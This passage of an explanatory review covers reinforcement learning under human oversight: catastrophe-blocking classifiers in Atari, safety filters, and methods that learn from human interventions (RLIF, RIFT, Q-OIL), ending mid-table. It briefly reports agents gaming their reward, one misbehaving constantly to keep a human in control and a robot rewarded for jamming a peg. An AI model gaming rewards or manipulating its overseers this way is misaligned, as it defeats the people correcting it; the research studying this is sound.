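The attempts became more than six times as frequent when the agent always took its most probable action, so they were not rare accidents of random choice. They fell only when the researchers stopped the learning, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. At 0.3, a catastrophic action can be the most probable one, and an agent that always takes its most probable action is then certain to take it. This probably explains the high figure in the second row.

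Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) explain how the forgetting happens in a short conference version of *Trial without Error*. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its new experience contains no examples of the penalty. If the agent stores its value estimates in a neural network rather than a table, updates for other situations can then distort its estimate for the catastrophic action, until it tries the action again and receives another penalty. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders gives the example of a self-driving car that would occasionally have to run people over to remember that doing so is bad.

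The table counts attempts by blocked agents, so it is indirect evidence about agents that were penalised but not blocked. The two groups seem to have relapsed at similar rates. The blocked agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames, which would be about 160 attempts in 16 million frames. The 2018 chart for penalised Pong agents covers a run of about that length, and its axis for total catastrophes ends at 80.

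Stopping the learning is only a partial solution, because a network stopped during a relapse would keep the mistake. The classifier doesn't change after the overseer leaves, so it can still block a bad action that the agent no longer avoids.

### Where to set the threshold

The classifier gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and the program blocks the action if the score is above a threshold. Suppose it gives three catastrophic moves scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and two harmless moves scores of 0.4 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.2 blocks all three catastrophic moves and one harmless move. Raising the threshold to 0.5 allows both harmless moves, but also allows the catastrophic move that scored 0.3.

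Saunders and colleagues cared much more about misses than false alarms. They recommend starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and gradually raising it until the agent can learn the task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives this approach some theoretical support by proving that training behind a safety filter doesn't lower an agent's final performance if the filter is permissive enough. However, the proof assumes a filter that never lets an unsafe action through, which a classifier trained on a few hours of examples can't guarantee.

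False alarms also become a larger share of the blocks as the agent improves. Early in the Pong experiment, about one frame in 166 contained a catastrophic attempt, but later it was about one in 100,000. A classifier that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions would raise fewer than two false alarms per catastrophic attempt at the start and about 1,000 later. As in the cart trial, the agent is also penalised for every false alarm, and with a penalty larger than the best possible return, a few false alarms could outweigh everything it earned. This evidently didn't happen in Pong, where the forbidden area was easy to recognise.

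Misses were the bigger problem in Road Runner. An early classifier worked well at first, but late in training the agent reached situations unlike those in the classifier's examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A classifier can therefore pass a test on examples from early training but fail later, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

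### How penalties skewed the overseer's data

In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. After the overseer blocked and penalised it for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had received no penalties. For many episodes it never moved under the middle or right barrier, so the overseer had no chance to label shots at them. A classifier trained on this data would have had examples of shots at only one of the three barriers.

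Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting the missing examples by waiting for the agent to move would take 70 hours of labelling. Instead, they alternated between starting episodes on the left, in the centre and on the right until the overseer had finished, then returned to the normal starting position.

The penalty causes a similar problem even when the agent continues to move around. The classifier needs examples of catastrophic attempts, but the penalty teaches the agent to stop making them. The researchers calculate the labour as follows:

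overseer's time = time per frame × frames per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed

In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 contained an attempt to enter the forbidden area, and 120 attempts were enough to train the classifier. This comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4 hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid the area and made only one attempt in 100,000 frames, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. An agent that learns quickly from penalties can therefore take longer to supervise.

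The human labour also increases when catastrophes occur only late in a game. Montezuma's Revenge has many rooms with ledges a player can fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all. Watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

They suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early in training, or calling the overseer back only when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation. The second method saves time only if the program reliably detects unfamiliar situations. In robotics, *UniIntervene++* goes further than the Atari classifier by training an agent to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person remains available to step in if that agent fails.

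### Filters that correct actions

Later researchers often replace the overseer with a safety filter, a program that uses a model of the robot to check each proposed action. If the action could break a safety rule, the filter changes it, usually to the closest safe action. This requires no human labels, but engineers must know how the robot moves and state the rules precisely.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four ways to record a corrected step. Three are the methods from the corridor example that keep the step, and the fourth stores both the penalised proposal and the safe action. Adding a penalty improved training in the paper's tests on balancing a pendulum and a simulated drone.

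*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why a penalty can help even if the filter is permanent. Suppose the largest safe thrust for a drone is 1. The filter changes proposals of 1.2 and 3 to 1, so both receive the same reward. The critic therefore learns to rate them equally, which gives the agent no reason to move from 3 towards the safe range. A penalty equal to the squared size of the correction lowers the reward by 0.04 for proposing 1.2 and by 4 for proposing 3, so the agent now gains by moving closer to 1.

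*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar penalty, equal to the size of the correction. It stores the proposed action to train the agent and the executed action to train a model of the environment.

Markgraf and colleagues compared agents without a penalty to agents with one of four penalty weights, keeping the other settings the same. The table gives average results for the TD3 algorithm on two tasks. Returns closer to zero are better.

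| Penalty weight | Drone return | Drone interventions | Navigation return | Navigation interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −49.4 | 194 | −34.2 | 84 |
| 0.1 | −49.8 | 170 | −34.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | −43.8 | 64 | −32.7 | 80 |
| 1 | −43.3 | 66 | −39.1 | 94 |
| 2 | −42.8 | 46 | −48.1 | 97 |

Results varied widely within each setting, so the small differences may mean little. But the larger penalties seem to have helped in the drone task and hurt in the navigation task. The drone has to hold a position well inside the safe range, so avoiding corrections also brings it closer to its goal. In the navigation task, an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, and the best route passes close to the obstacle. A second algorithm, A2C, did even worse there. Its average return fell from −19.5 without a penalty to −50.2 with a penalty weight of 1, while interventions rose from 57 to 100.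 Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor returns to the difficulty of balancing safety against the task, but this doesn't explain why penalising interventions led to more of them.

A badly chosen penalty can also stop an agent from doing its task. In a small grid world, Goodall and Belardinelli found that two ways of penalising an agent for approaching danger made it settle on the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward. A third improved both safety and reward. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising specific bad actions rather than a lack of progress, and always keeping a reward for completing the task.

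### Removing the filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) directly tested whether agents trained with a filter can do without it. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits slightly narrower than the figure itself. A filter corrected its actions during training, and a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction reduced its reward. They then tested each agent with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250.

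| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |

A penalty weight of 1 gave the highest return with the filter, but the same agent could hardly fly the course without it, because it had learned to propose actions that worked only after correction. A weight of 10 lowered the return with the filter by less than 2%. Without the filter, it prevented this failure on average and raised the return by 180 points, although results still varied a lot. The best weight therefore depends on whether the filter will stay in place.

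The return also doesn't show whether the drone flew safely. All the agents broke the limits when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations. The agent trained without a filter earned its 222 points partly because nothing kept it inside the limits. During training, it broke them in 83% of its steps, compared with about 0.2% for the filtered agents.

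*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) studies teams of simulated robots that have to avoid each other and fixed obstacles. Agents trained with SAC, a common actor-critic algorithm, and a safety filter collided in 98% of episodes once the researchers removed the filter. The filter had prevented the agents from experiencing the consequences of unsafe actions. It had also kept them away from near-collisions, so they hadn't learned how to get out of them. An earlier method that also trains with a filter, but adds a safety term to the reward, still led to collisions in up to 44% of episodes when each robot could sense only its surroundings.

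Gadipudi and colleagues' method learns values only from the safe actions that the robots executed. It also constructs artificial near-collisions, computes the filter's action for each one and trains the agent to copy that action. Like the extra starting positions in Space Invaders, these examples fill a gap in the data, but no robot has to enter the dangerous situation. With the same limited sensing, the resulting agents had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter. When each robot had a view of the whole scene instead, up to 8.3% of episodes ended in a collision, compared with up to 67.3% for the earlier method.

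## Learning only from the penalty for being stopped

The Atari agents received their penalties on top of a game score, but many robot tasks have no score. It is hard to write a program that measures how well a robot has unfolded a cloth, but a person watching can easily tell when the robot is going wrong. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the person's decision to step in as the only reward signal.

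In RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), the agent acts until an expert takes over. The program gives a reward of −1 to the agent's last step before the takeover and 0 to all other steps. The expert may control the robot for a few steps and then hand it back, and this can happen several times in one episode. An off-policy algorithm learns from all the steps, both the agent's and the expert's.

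With these rewards, a Q-value is minus the discounted number of future interventions. If the discount factor is 0.99, an action that leads to a single penalty ten steps later is worth about −0.90, and an action that never leads to one is worth 0. The agent never learns how much task reward it is earning, so the method works only if a policy with few interventions also has a high unaided value.

The usual alternative is imitation. In HG-DAgger, a standard imitation method, the expert also takes over when the agent does badly, but the agent learns to copy the expert's corrections. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent trained to imitate the driver learns to slam on the brakes, whereas one trained to avoid interventions has an incentive to stay out of that situation.

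### What the expert has to notice

RLIF doesn't need an expert who can do the task well, but it does need one who can recognise bad actions. Luo and colleagues assume that the expert intervenes with probability β when

Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Q_ref represents the expert's judgement of how good an action is, which may be much better than the expert's own skill. The tolerance δ is an intervention threshold. If δ is 2 and the expert's action is worth 50, an agent's action worth 49 passes and one worth 47 does not. With β = 0.95, the expert misses 5% of the bad actions and interrupts 5% of the acceptable ones.

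Their main theorem limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

best value − learned value ≤ min(best − reference, best − expert) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here "reference" is the value of the policy behind the expert's judgement, and "expert" is the value of the expert's own behaviour. The learned policy's action differs from that of each of these two policies in some share of visited states, and ε is the larger of the two shares.

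Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the reference 98 and the expert 90, with δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. The last term is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 5, so RLIF loses at most 2 + 5 = 7. The corresponding limit for imitation depends only on the expert's skill and is 10 + 5 = 15. A larger tolerance δ raises these limits sharply because small losses add up over many steps. If δ were 1, the last term would be 50 and RLIF could lose up to 52, so its policy could be worth less than half the best one.

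The theorem covers only moderately weak experts, because its proof assumes that the expert's own behaviour would pass the test for interventions, judged by the reference. An expert who gives up at most δ per step can be at most δ / (1 − γ) worse than the reference in total, which is 10 in this example. The experiments used experts far weaker than this limit allows.

### Weak experts with good judgement

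Luo and colleagues simulated experts with different levels of skill on three standard tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. The pen scores below are success rates in percent. For the other tasks, 100 is the score of a strong reference policy, and some experts exceeded it. The DAgger column gives the best of four imitation variants.

| Task and expert's level | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | Best DAgger variant | Copying demonstrations only |
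|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88 | 43 | 79 | 54 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walker, 110% | 109 | 107 | 113 | 44 |
| Walker, 20% | 103 | 19 | 20 | 44 |
| Hopper, 110% | 109 | 94 | 87 | 65 |
| Hopper, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

Imitation was competitive with RLIF when the experts were strong, and slightly better on the walker. Its performance dropped so much with weak experts that the agents did worse than if they had only copied the initial demonstrations, without any corrections. On the two walking tasks, RLIF performed almost as well with weak experts as with strong ones.

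The simulated experts in the RLIF column were unusual in combining poor skill with excellent judgement. Luo and colleagues also varied the judgement on the walker task. When an expert with a skill level of 20% used a 110% policy to judge when to step in, the agent scored 103. When the judgement came from a 10% policy instead, the score fell to 34. An expert with a skill level of 110% but the same poor judgement produced an average score of 79, though results varied enormously between runs. Knowing when to step in therefore seems to matter more for RLIF than knowing what to do afterwards.

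The interventions can't explain all of RLIF's success. In these simulations, the expert compared the agent's action with the expert's own, so an agent that copied a weak expert exactly would have set off only the 5% of false alarms. The penalty alone gave it little incentive to improve further. Yet the hopper agent scored 75 with a weak expert who intervened at random, when the timing revealed nothing about the agent's actions. The initial demonstrations probably helped, because they came from strong policies and the program gave every step in them a reward of 0, the highest possible.

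Luo and colleagues then trained a real robot arm under a person's supervision, starting from five mediocre demonstrations. The person took control by touching a 3D mouse, and the step before the touch received the penalty. After six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes, the robot fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds of training to unfold a cloth, it succeeded in 95% of trials.

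### Why many policies tie

Pronovost and colleagues, whose work on recording emergency stops came up earlier, examine what an agent learns when avoiding interventions is its only goal. Their analysis uses the occupancy measure, which describes how much of its discounted time a policy spends on each combination of state and action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × sum over steps t of γᵗ × (chance of being in s and taking a at step t)

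Suppose the robot starts in square 2 of the three-square corridor, with γ = 0.9. Under one policy it goes straight to the charging dock, and under another it moves back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever.

| Policy | Right in 2 | Right in 3 | Left in 3 | Left in 1 | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the dock | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Pace back and forth | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

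Let φ(s, a) be the chance that the operator stops the robot when it takes action a in state s. The total penalty is the sum of each entry of the occupancy measure times its φ, divided by 1 − γ. If the operator stops the robot only from stepping towards the stairwell, φ is 1 for "left in 1" and 0 for everything else. Both policies then have a penalty of 0, although the first earns a discounted reward of 0.9 and the second earns nothing. A policy that mixes the two also has a penalty of 0.

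The geometry explains why such ties are common. If we treat the entries of each occupancy measure as coordinates, every policy becomes a point, and together the points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The total penalty changes at a constant rate in any direction, so the points with the lowest penalty form a corner, an edge or a whole face, and the answer is unique only if they form a corner. With a loose rule, the agent can end up anywhere on a large face, and most policies on that face may not do the task.

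A stricter stopping rule shrinks the set of optimal policies. If the operator stops the robot every time it steps left, the pacing policy incurs a penalty and only the route to the dock avoids one. The penalty for each stop is still 1. Raising it to 100 under the looser rule would not have separated the two policies, because the operator would never stop the robot under either one and both would still have a total penalty of 0.

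### A lander that stays off the ground

The same problem occurs in a harder task, landing a simulated moon lander. Pronovost and colleagues recorded an expert's flights and looked for situations the expert never entered, such as descending fast near the ground. An automatic operator then stopped the lander whenever it entered one of them.

RLIF learned to avoid the stops, but it did so by keeping the lander away from the ground, where descending too fast would get it stopped. The learned policies also differed widely from run to run, as one would expect when the penalty doesn't favour any particular way of avoiding stops.

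The operator in this example made no mistakes. Every stop was justified, and an agent that landed like the expert would never have been stopped. But the stopping rule covered only safe descent, and the agent had no other source of information about the need to land.

### Using a prior policy to break the tie

Pronovost and colleagues propose to supply the missing information through a prior policy, which might come from copying a few demonstrations. It doesn't have to be good, but it should at least attempt the task. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning or RIFT, adjusts the prior policy to maximise

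expected discounted reward − ω × expected discounted divergence from the prior

The reward is again −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise. The divergence measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the prior's in each state the agent visits. If the new policy always takes the same action in a state, the divergence there is log(1/p), where p is the prior's probability of that action.

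Suppose the prior policy in the corridor steps right 90% of the time in every square. A policy that always goes right adds log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, to the divergence at each step, while one that steps left in square 3 adds log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, each time it does so. Over a run from square 2, the discounted divergence is 0.20 for going to the dock and about 11.5 for pacing. With ω = 0.001, these become penalties of 0.0002 and 0.0115. Both are tiny compared with the penalty of 1 for a stop, so the agent still avoids the stairs. But since neither going to the dock nor pacing is ever stopped, the difference is enough to make the agent prefer the dock.

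If ω were 100, the robot would instead keep taking the prior's occasional step towards the stairs. Never stepping left in square 1 would incur a penalty of 100 × 0.11 = 11 on each visit for departing from the prior, far more than the penalty it would avoid by preventing stops. In the lander experiments, an ω of 100 left the policy close to the prior, with no improvement.

RIFT learned to land under the rule about fast descents. It also learned to land when Pronovost and colleagues changed the rule to stop some of the expert's own landings. The agent then approached the ground more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. But RIFT still depended on the rule covering the relevant danger. When the rule covered only the horizontal dimension, some RIFT landers crashed into the ground because falling too fast never triggered a stop.

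### When a penalty improves the prior

RIFT's guarantee is about getting closer to the expert, as measured by how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the states the expert visits. Pronovost and colleagues prove that a small intervention penalty reduces this difference if

sum over s and a of φ(s, a) × (μ_agent(s, a) − μ_expert(s, a)) > 0

The first part of the sum is the share of the agent's discounted steps at which the operator would stop it, and the second is the same share for the expert. The condition therefore holds when the operator would stop the agent more often than they would stop the expert. This is much easier to meet than the requirement that interventions single out one policy. The corridor's loose rule meets it because the operator stops a prior policy that sometimes heads for the stairs but doesn't stop an expert that goes to the dock.

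If the operator stops agents at random, φ is the same everywhere and the sum is zero, because each occupancy measure adds up to 1. If the operator tends to stop agents that are about to finish, the sum can be negative, in which case the penalty moves the agent away from the expert.

The guarantee covers only the direction of a small first adjustment, and Pronovost and colleagues stress that RIFT needn't converge to the expert's policy. Nobody can fully check the condition in advance, since the expert's occupancy measure is usually unknown. RIFT also requires the program to record stops as truncations, because terminations add a hidden penalty.

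### Loose rules, missed stops and false alarms

In the main experiments, the operator stopped the lander whenever its action was worse than the best action by more than B points, according to a policy trained on the true reward. Pronovost and colleagues set B to 1, 3 and 5. With B = 5, twenty slightly bad actions could lose the lander roughly 100 of the 200 points needed for a successful landing without triggering a stop.

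RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF at all three thresholds, and the gain was largest at the loosest one. The best ω rose as the rule became looser, because the agent then had to rely more on the prior. The same pattern held for a simulated running robot, where an ω of 0.001 worked best under strict rules and 0.01 under loose ones. An ω within a factor of ten of the best value was usually good enough.

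Further tests added errors to the operator's decisions. The table gives success rates.

| Operator's errors | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Misses 90% of the moments that call for a stop | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Misses 99% of them | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| At least one false stop in 90% of normal-length episodes | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| At least one false stop in 99% of them | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Missed stops did little harm to RIFT. If the operator misses 99% of the stops they should make, the average penalty for a bad action falls from 1 to 0.01, which can still outweigh a divergence term multiplied by 0.001. False stops are worse because they also end the episode. A 99% chance of a false stop during a 200-step landing is about 2.3% per step, so runs last about 44 steps on average. The agent then rarely reaches the part of the flight it most needs to practise, and RIFT's advantage over RLIF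 almost disappears.

RIFT also gains little when the prior contains no information about the task beyond what the interventions provide. In one test, Pronovost and colleagues used a prior policy that had learned only from intervention penalties. It succeeded about half the time, much like the prior in the main experiments, but RIFT with this prior did no better than RLIF. With a random prior, RIFT did worse than RLIF. A prior's success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether it adds anything the interventions don't.

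### Labelling the human's action as well

When the operator takes over, the correction can supply some of this missing information. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on both the human's actions and the agent's actions that the human overrode, without a task reward.

When interventions are the only source of reward, ordinary bootstrapping can't use a reward of −1 for the agent's overridden actions, because those actions never happened and nobody knows which states they would have led to. This leaves only a reward of +1 for the human's actions, given at every step under human control. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues found that an agent trained this way learned to misbehave constantly so that the human would stay in control.

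Their method sets the Q-values directly instead. For each step under human control, it trains the network to reduce

(Q(s, human's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, agent's action) + 1)²

The value of the human's action therefore moves towards 1, and the value of the overridden action towards −1. Peng and colleagues call these proxy values because neither estimates a reward or a count of interventions. Ordinary bootstrapping with a reward of 0 then spreads them to other steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step that leads to a state where the human's action is worth 1 gets a target of 0.99.

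That last number differs from what RLIF would assign, since RLIF gives −1 to the step just before a takeover. Here, that step can get a high value because the agent now has a good action available in the state it reaches. Labels like these teach the agent how to recover from trouble, but on their own they give it little reason to avoid trouble.

Peng and colleagues tested the method with real people, mainly on simulated driving. The results below are from the MetaDrive simulator, where the agents drove without human intervention on roads they had not seen in training.

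| Method | Task reward? | Training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy Value Propagation | No | 40,000 | 0.86 |
| The same, without bootstrapping | No | 40,500 | 0.22 |
| The same, with a task reward | Yes | 40,000 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | No | 51,000 | 0.05 |
| SAC | Yes | 1,000,000 | 0.82 |

The agent matched SAC with 4% of the training steps, but a person had to drive for 37% of those steps. Without bootstrapping, the labels affected only the states where someone had taken over, and the agent usually failed. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, the agent took 16 minutes to learn to drive a route, with about 1,200 steps of human control.

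The comparison with HG-DAgger is less certain than the gap suggests, because Peng and colleagues ran some conditions only once and reported the best version from each run. They also assume that the human demonstrates good actions, and acknowledge that poor ones harm learning. Proxy Value Propagation can therefore learn a task from a person who stops the agent only for dangerous behaviour, provided that the person drives well afterwards. RLIF instead requires well-timed interventions but can tolerate clumsy corrections.

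### What the interventions must reveal

A penalty is enough by itself only if every policy that fails at the task causes more interventions than some policy that succeeds. Intervening only when there is danger rarely meets this condition, because doing nothing is usually safe. The operator would also have to step in when the agent is idle. People may do this naturally, since *Q-OIL* (2026) found that human takeovers tend to follow a period of stalled or declining progress rather than a single bad action.

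When an operator stops an idle agent, however, the penalty falls on whichever step came last. If the corridor operator stops the robot after ten steps of pacing, the tenth step, left from square 3, receives the penalty, although it was no worse than the four earlier steps left from that square. The state also has to include how long the robot has been pacing. Otherwise, the same step left from square 3 will sometimes lead to a stop and sometimes not, and the estimate will average the two cases.

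A task reward solves idleness more directly. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot a reward of 10 for completing its task and subtracts 1 for the step before an intervention. A robot that hovers safely still earns nothing, but one that finishes now earns 10. *GAINS* reports a success rate 22% higher than RLIF's, but its method also differs in how it estimates values and chooses actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task reward.

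Once the agent has a task reward, the size of the penalty matters again, as it did with the Atari scores. With a discount factor of 0.99, finishing after 100 steps is worth about 3.7 and finishing after 69 steps is worth 5. An agent would therefore accept an intervention, with a penalty of at most 1, to save 31 steps.

The rescue problem from the cart trial also arises here. If a person takes over a failing robot and finishes the job, the episode includes a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 1. A learner that averaged whole episodes would value the rescued run at 9, before discounting, although the robot alone would have earned 0. A penalty of 10 would remove this bias. Zhang and colleagues' method can avoid much of the error because it bootstraps from the action the agent would take next, rather than from what the person did. This works only if the agent's estimates are accurate for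 states where a person usually had control during training.

Adding a task reward doesn't always help. When Peng and colleagues added the simulator's built-in reward to Proxy Value Propagation, the success rate fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in MetaDrive and from 0.73 to 0.47 in CARLA, another driving simulator. They suggest that this reward may not have matched what the human drivers wanted, in which case the agent was learning from conflicting signals.

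## Robots that people correct during training

Most systems for training robots today combine a reward for finishing the task with corrections from a person. HIL-SERL is the starting point for most of the methods in this section. In it, a robot arm receives a reward only when it completes its task, and a person can override the arm at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers it.

The program trains on small random batches of stored steps. Half of each batch comes from the main replay buffer, which holds every step the robot or the person takes during training, and half from a smaller buffer with only the demonstrations and the person's corrections. Suppose the robot has taken 9,000 steps, the person 1,000, and the demonstrations contain another 1,000. The main buffer then holds 10,000 steps and the smaller one 2,000, so the program draws each of the person's steps six times as often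 as each of the robot's. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, consider this extra weight a key reason such methods work, because early successes are rare and come mostly from people. But it also means that the robot learns from each correction far more often than from each of its own failures.

### How a rescue credits the mistake

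In this invented example, a robot arm has to push a peg into a hole. It can lower the peg straight, which lines it up, or tilt it, which jams it. One training episode has three steps:

1. The robot tilts the peg and jams it. The reward is 0.
2. The person takes over, frees the peg and lines it up. The reward is 0.
3. The person returns control and the robot pushes the peg in. The reward is 1.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, the estimated value is 1 for pushing the lined-up peg and 0.9 for freeing the jammed peg. Tilting the peg, one step earlier, is a mistake, but its estimated value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, almost as high as the 0.9 for the correct move of lowering the peg straight. Without help, the peg would have stayed jammed and tilting would have earned nothing.

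Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, describe this as a general problem with rescued episodes. They divide each episode into normal, faulty and human-controlled steps, and argue that the usual update carries the final reward back through all of them, so the robot learns to repeat the faulty steps.

The amount of credit that reaches the mistake depends on how the program values the jammed state.

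| Value of the jammed state | Target for tilting |
|---|---|
| The person's move, worth 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The robot's own next move, correctly valued at 0 | 0 |
| The robot's own next move, wrongly valued at 0.8 | 0.72 |

HIL-SERL calculates the target using the move that the robot's current policy would make. If that move is to press harder, which achieves nothing, an accurate critic would give tilting a target of 0. But if the person takes over every time the peg jams, the critic gets no data on what happens when the robot presses harder. All its examples from the jammed state end well, so a neural network is likely to predict success for untried moves too.

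The estimate of 0.81 can also become correct. Once the robot has learned to free the peg by itself, tilting adds only one step and is worth 0.81 even without help. The unbiased penalty equals the gain from the person's help, so it shrinks from 0.81 to 0 during training, and a fixed penalty can match it only briefly.

Some designers reward the correction itself so that the robot learns it faster. With a bonus of 0.2 for freeing the peg, that move is worth 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. If the critic passes this value back, tilting is worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, more than the 0.9 for lowering the peg straight. The robot then has an incentive to jam the peg, like the driving agent that misbehaved to keep its human in control. For a mistake that adds one extra step, this happens whenever the bonus is larger than 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a bonus of just over 0.01 is enough.

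### When people step in, and how well they correct

To study real corrections, *Q-OIL* recruited eight people with experience operating robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The resulting 24 training runs totaled about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for roughly 40,000 of them. The researchers also trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge the robot's actions and the corrections.

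Unlike the simulated operators in the RLIF experiments, the participants didn't react to single bad actions. The robot's actions were about as good at the moments when people took over as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. *Q-OIL* turns this into a threshold on the change in value V over the last k steps:

chance of intervening = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

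The fitted values are k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377. If the value has dropped from 0.60 to 0.40 over nine steps, the change of −0.20 is past the threshold δ, and the chance of an intervention is 0.599. If the value has stayed at 0.60, the chance is 0.377. The fitted threshold therefore raises the chance of an intervention after a clear loss of value, but not after a pause in progress.

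On held-out data, 17.5% of the moments selected by this rule were real interventions, compared with 11.4% for a rule based on single actions and 8.4% for random guesses. It also found 61% of all interventions, compared with 45% for the single-action rule and 8% for random guesses. Recent progress therefore predicts interventions better than single actions do, but it leaves much of people's timing unexplained. The participants' instructions may also have influenced the result, since the paper says they intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress.

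Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, start from a different assumption. In their model, a person compares the value of their own next action with what they expect from the robot, and subtracts the effort of intervening, c:

chance of intervening = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a robot's hand is moving quickly towards a jar and c is 2. If the jar is glass and the person's own action would be better by 3, the chance that they intervene is Φ(1), or 84%. If the jar is plastic and the difference is only 1, the chance is Φ(−1), or 16%. The robot can also learn from moments when nobody intervenes, because they suggest its behaviour was good enough. *Q-OIL* didn't test this exact formula, but if people usually wait until the robot stalls before they intervene, a few steps without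 an intervention are only weak evidence of approval.

The corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, only 51.8% to 69.9% of them had a higher value than the action the robot would have taken. On average, a corrective action led to a path 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for people's complete demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than it started. Even so, some good corrections may have conflicted with what the robot eventually learned, such as steering it towards the left side of an object when its final policy grasps the right side.

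### Keeping a bonus away from the mistake

Because corrections are unreliable, *Q-OIL* doesn't treat them as the right answers. It gives them a small bonus to encourage the robot to explore similar moves, and it trains two critics to keep the bonus from spreading backwards:

task target = reward + γ × task estimate for the next state

optimistic target = reward + bonus + γ × task estimate for the next state

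The robot's own steps have a bonus of 0. Both targets use the task critic's estimate for the next state, so a bonus can affect the step on which the person acted but not the steps before it. The policy is trained mainly to follow the optimistic critic and weakly to imitate the corrections.

For the peg, with a bonus of 0.2 and the person's correction as the value of the jammed state, the estimates are:

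| Action | Task critic | One critic with bonus | Separate optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the peg straight | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tilt the peg | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Free the jammed peg | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The separation removes the bonus from tilting but leaves the 0.81 that comes from the rescued success. Even without the bonus, the robot is still credited for the person's work.

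The bonus also shrinks as the robot improves. If people have freed the peg 10 times and the robot has done it 90 times by itself, the average bonus for that move is a tenth of the original. An action that only people take would keep its full bonus, at least if the estimates are stored in a table.

The researchers tested the separation by training with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated tasks. Success stayed about the same across this range with two critics, but with one critic it fell as the bonus grew, and training failed at the highest values. In a 20-by-20 grid, the single critic spread the bonus to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on its way to the goal.

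Four people then trained simulated robots with six methods on two tasks, in 48 runs. *Q-OIL*'s method had the highest success rate. Robots trained with HIL-SERL's method or RLIF did not learn the tasks within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. *Q-OIL* also reports that, on a real arm supervised by one person, its method had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the other methods, with about 30% less human effort.

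The most direct evidence that the bonus helps comes from two tasks with a two-armed robot. The comparison method imitated the corrections and learned from the task reward in the same way, but had no bonus.

| Task | Success with bonus | Success without bonus | Steps under human control, with and without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
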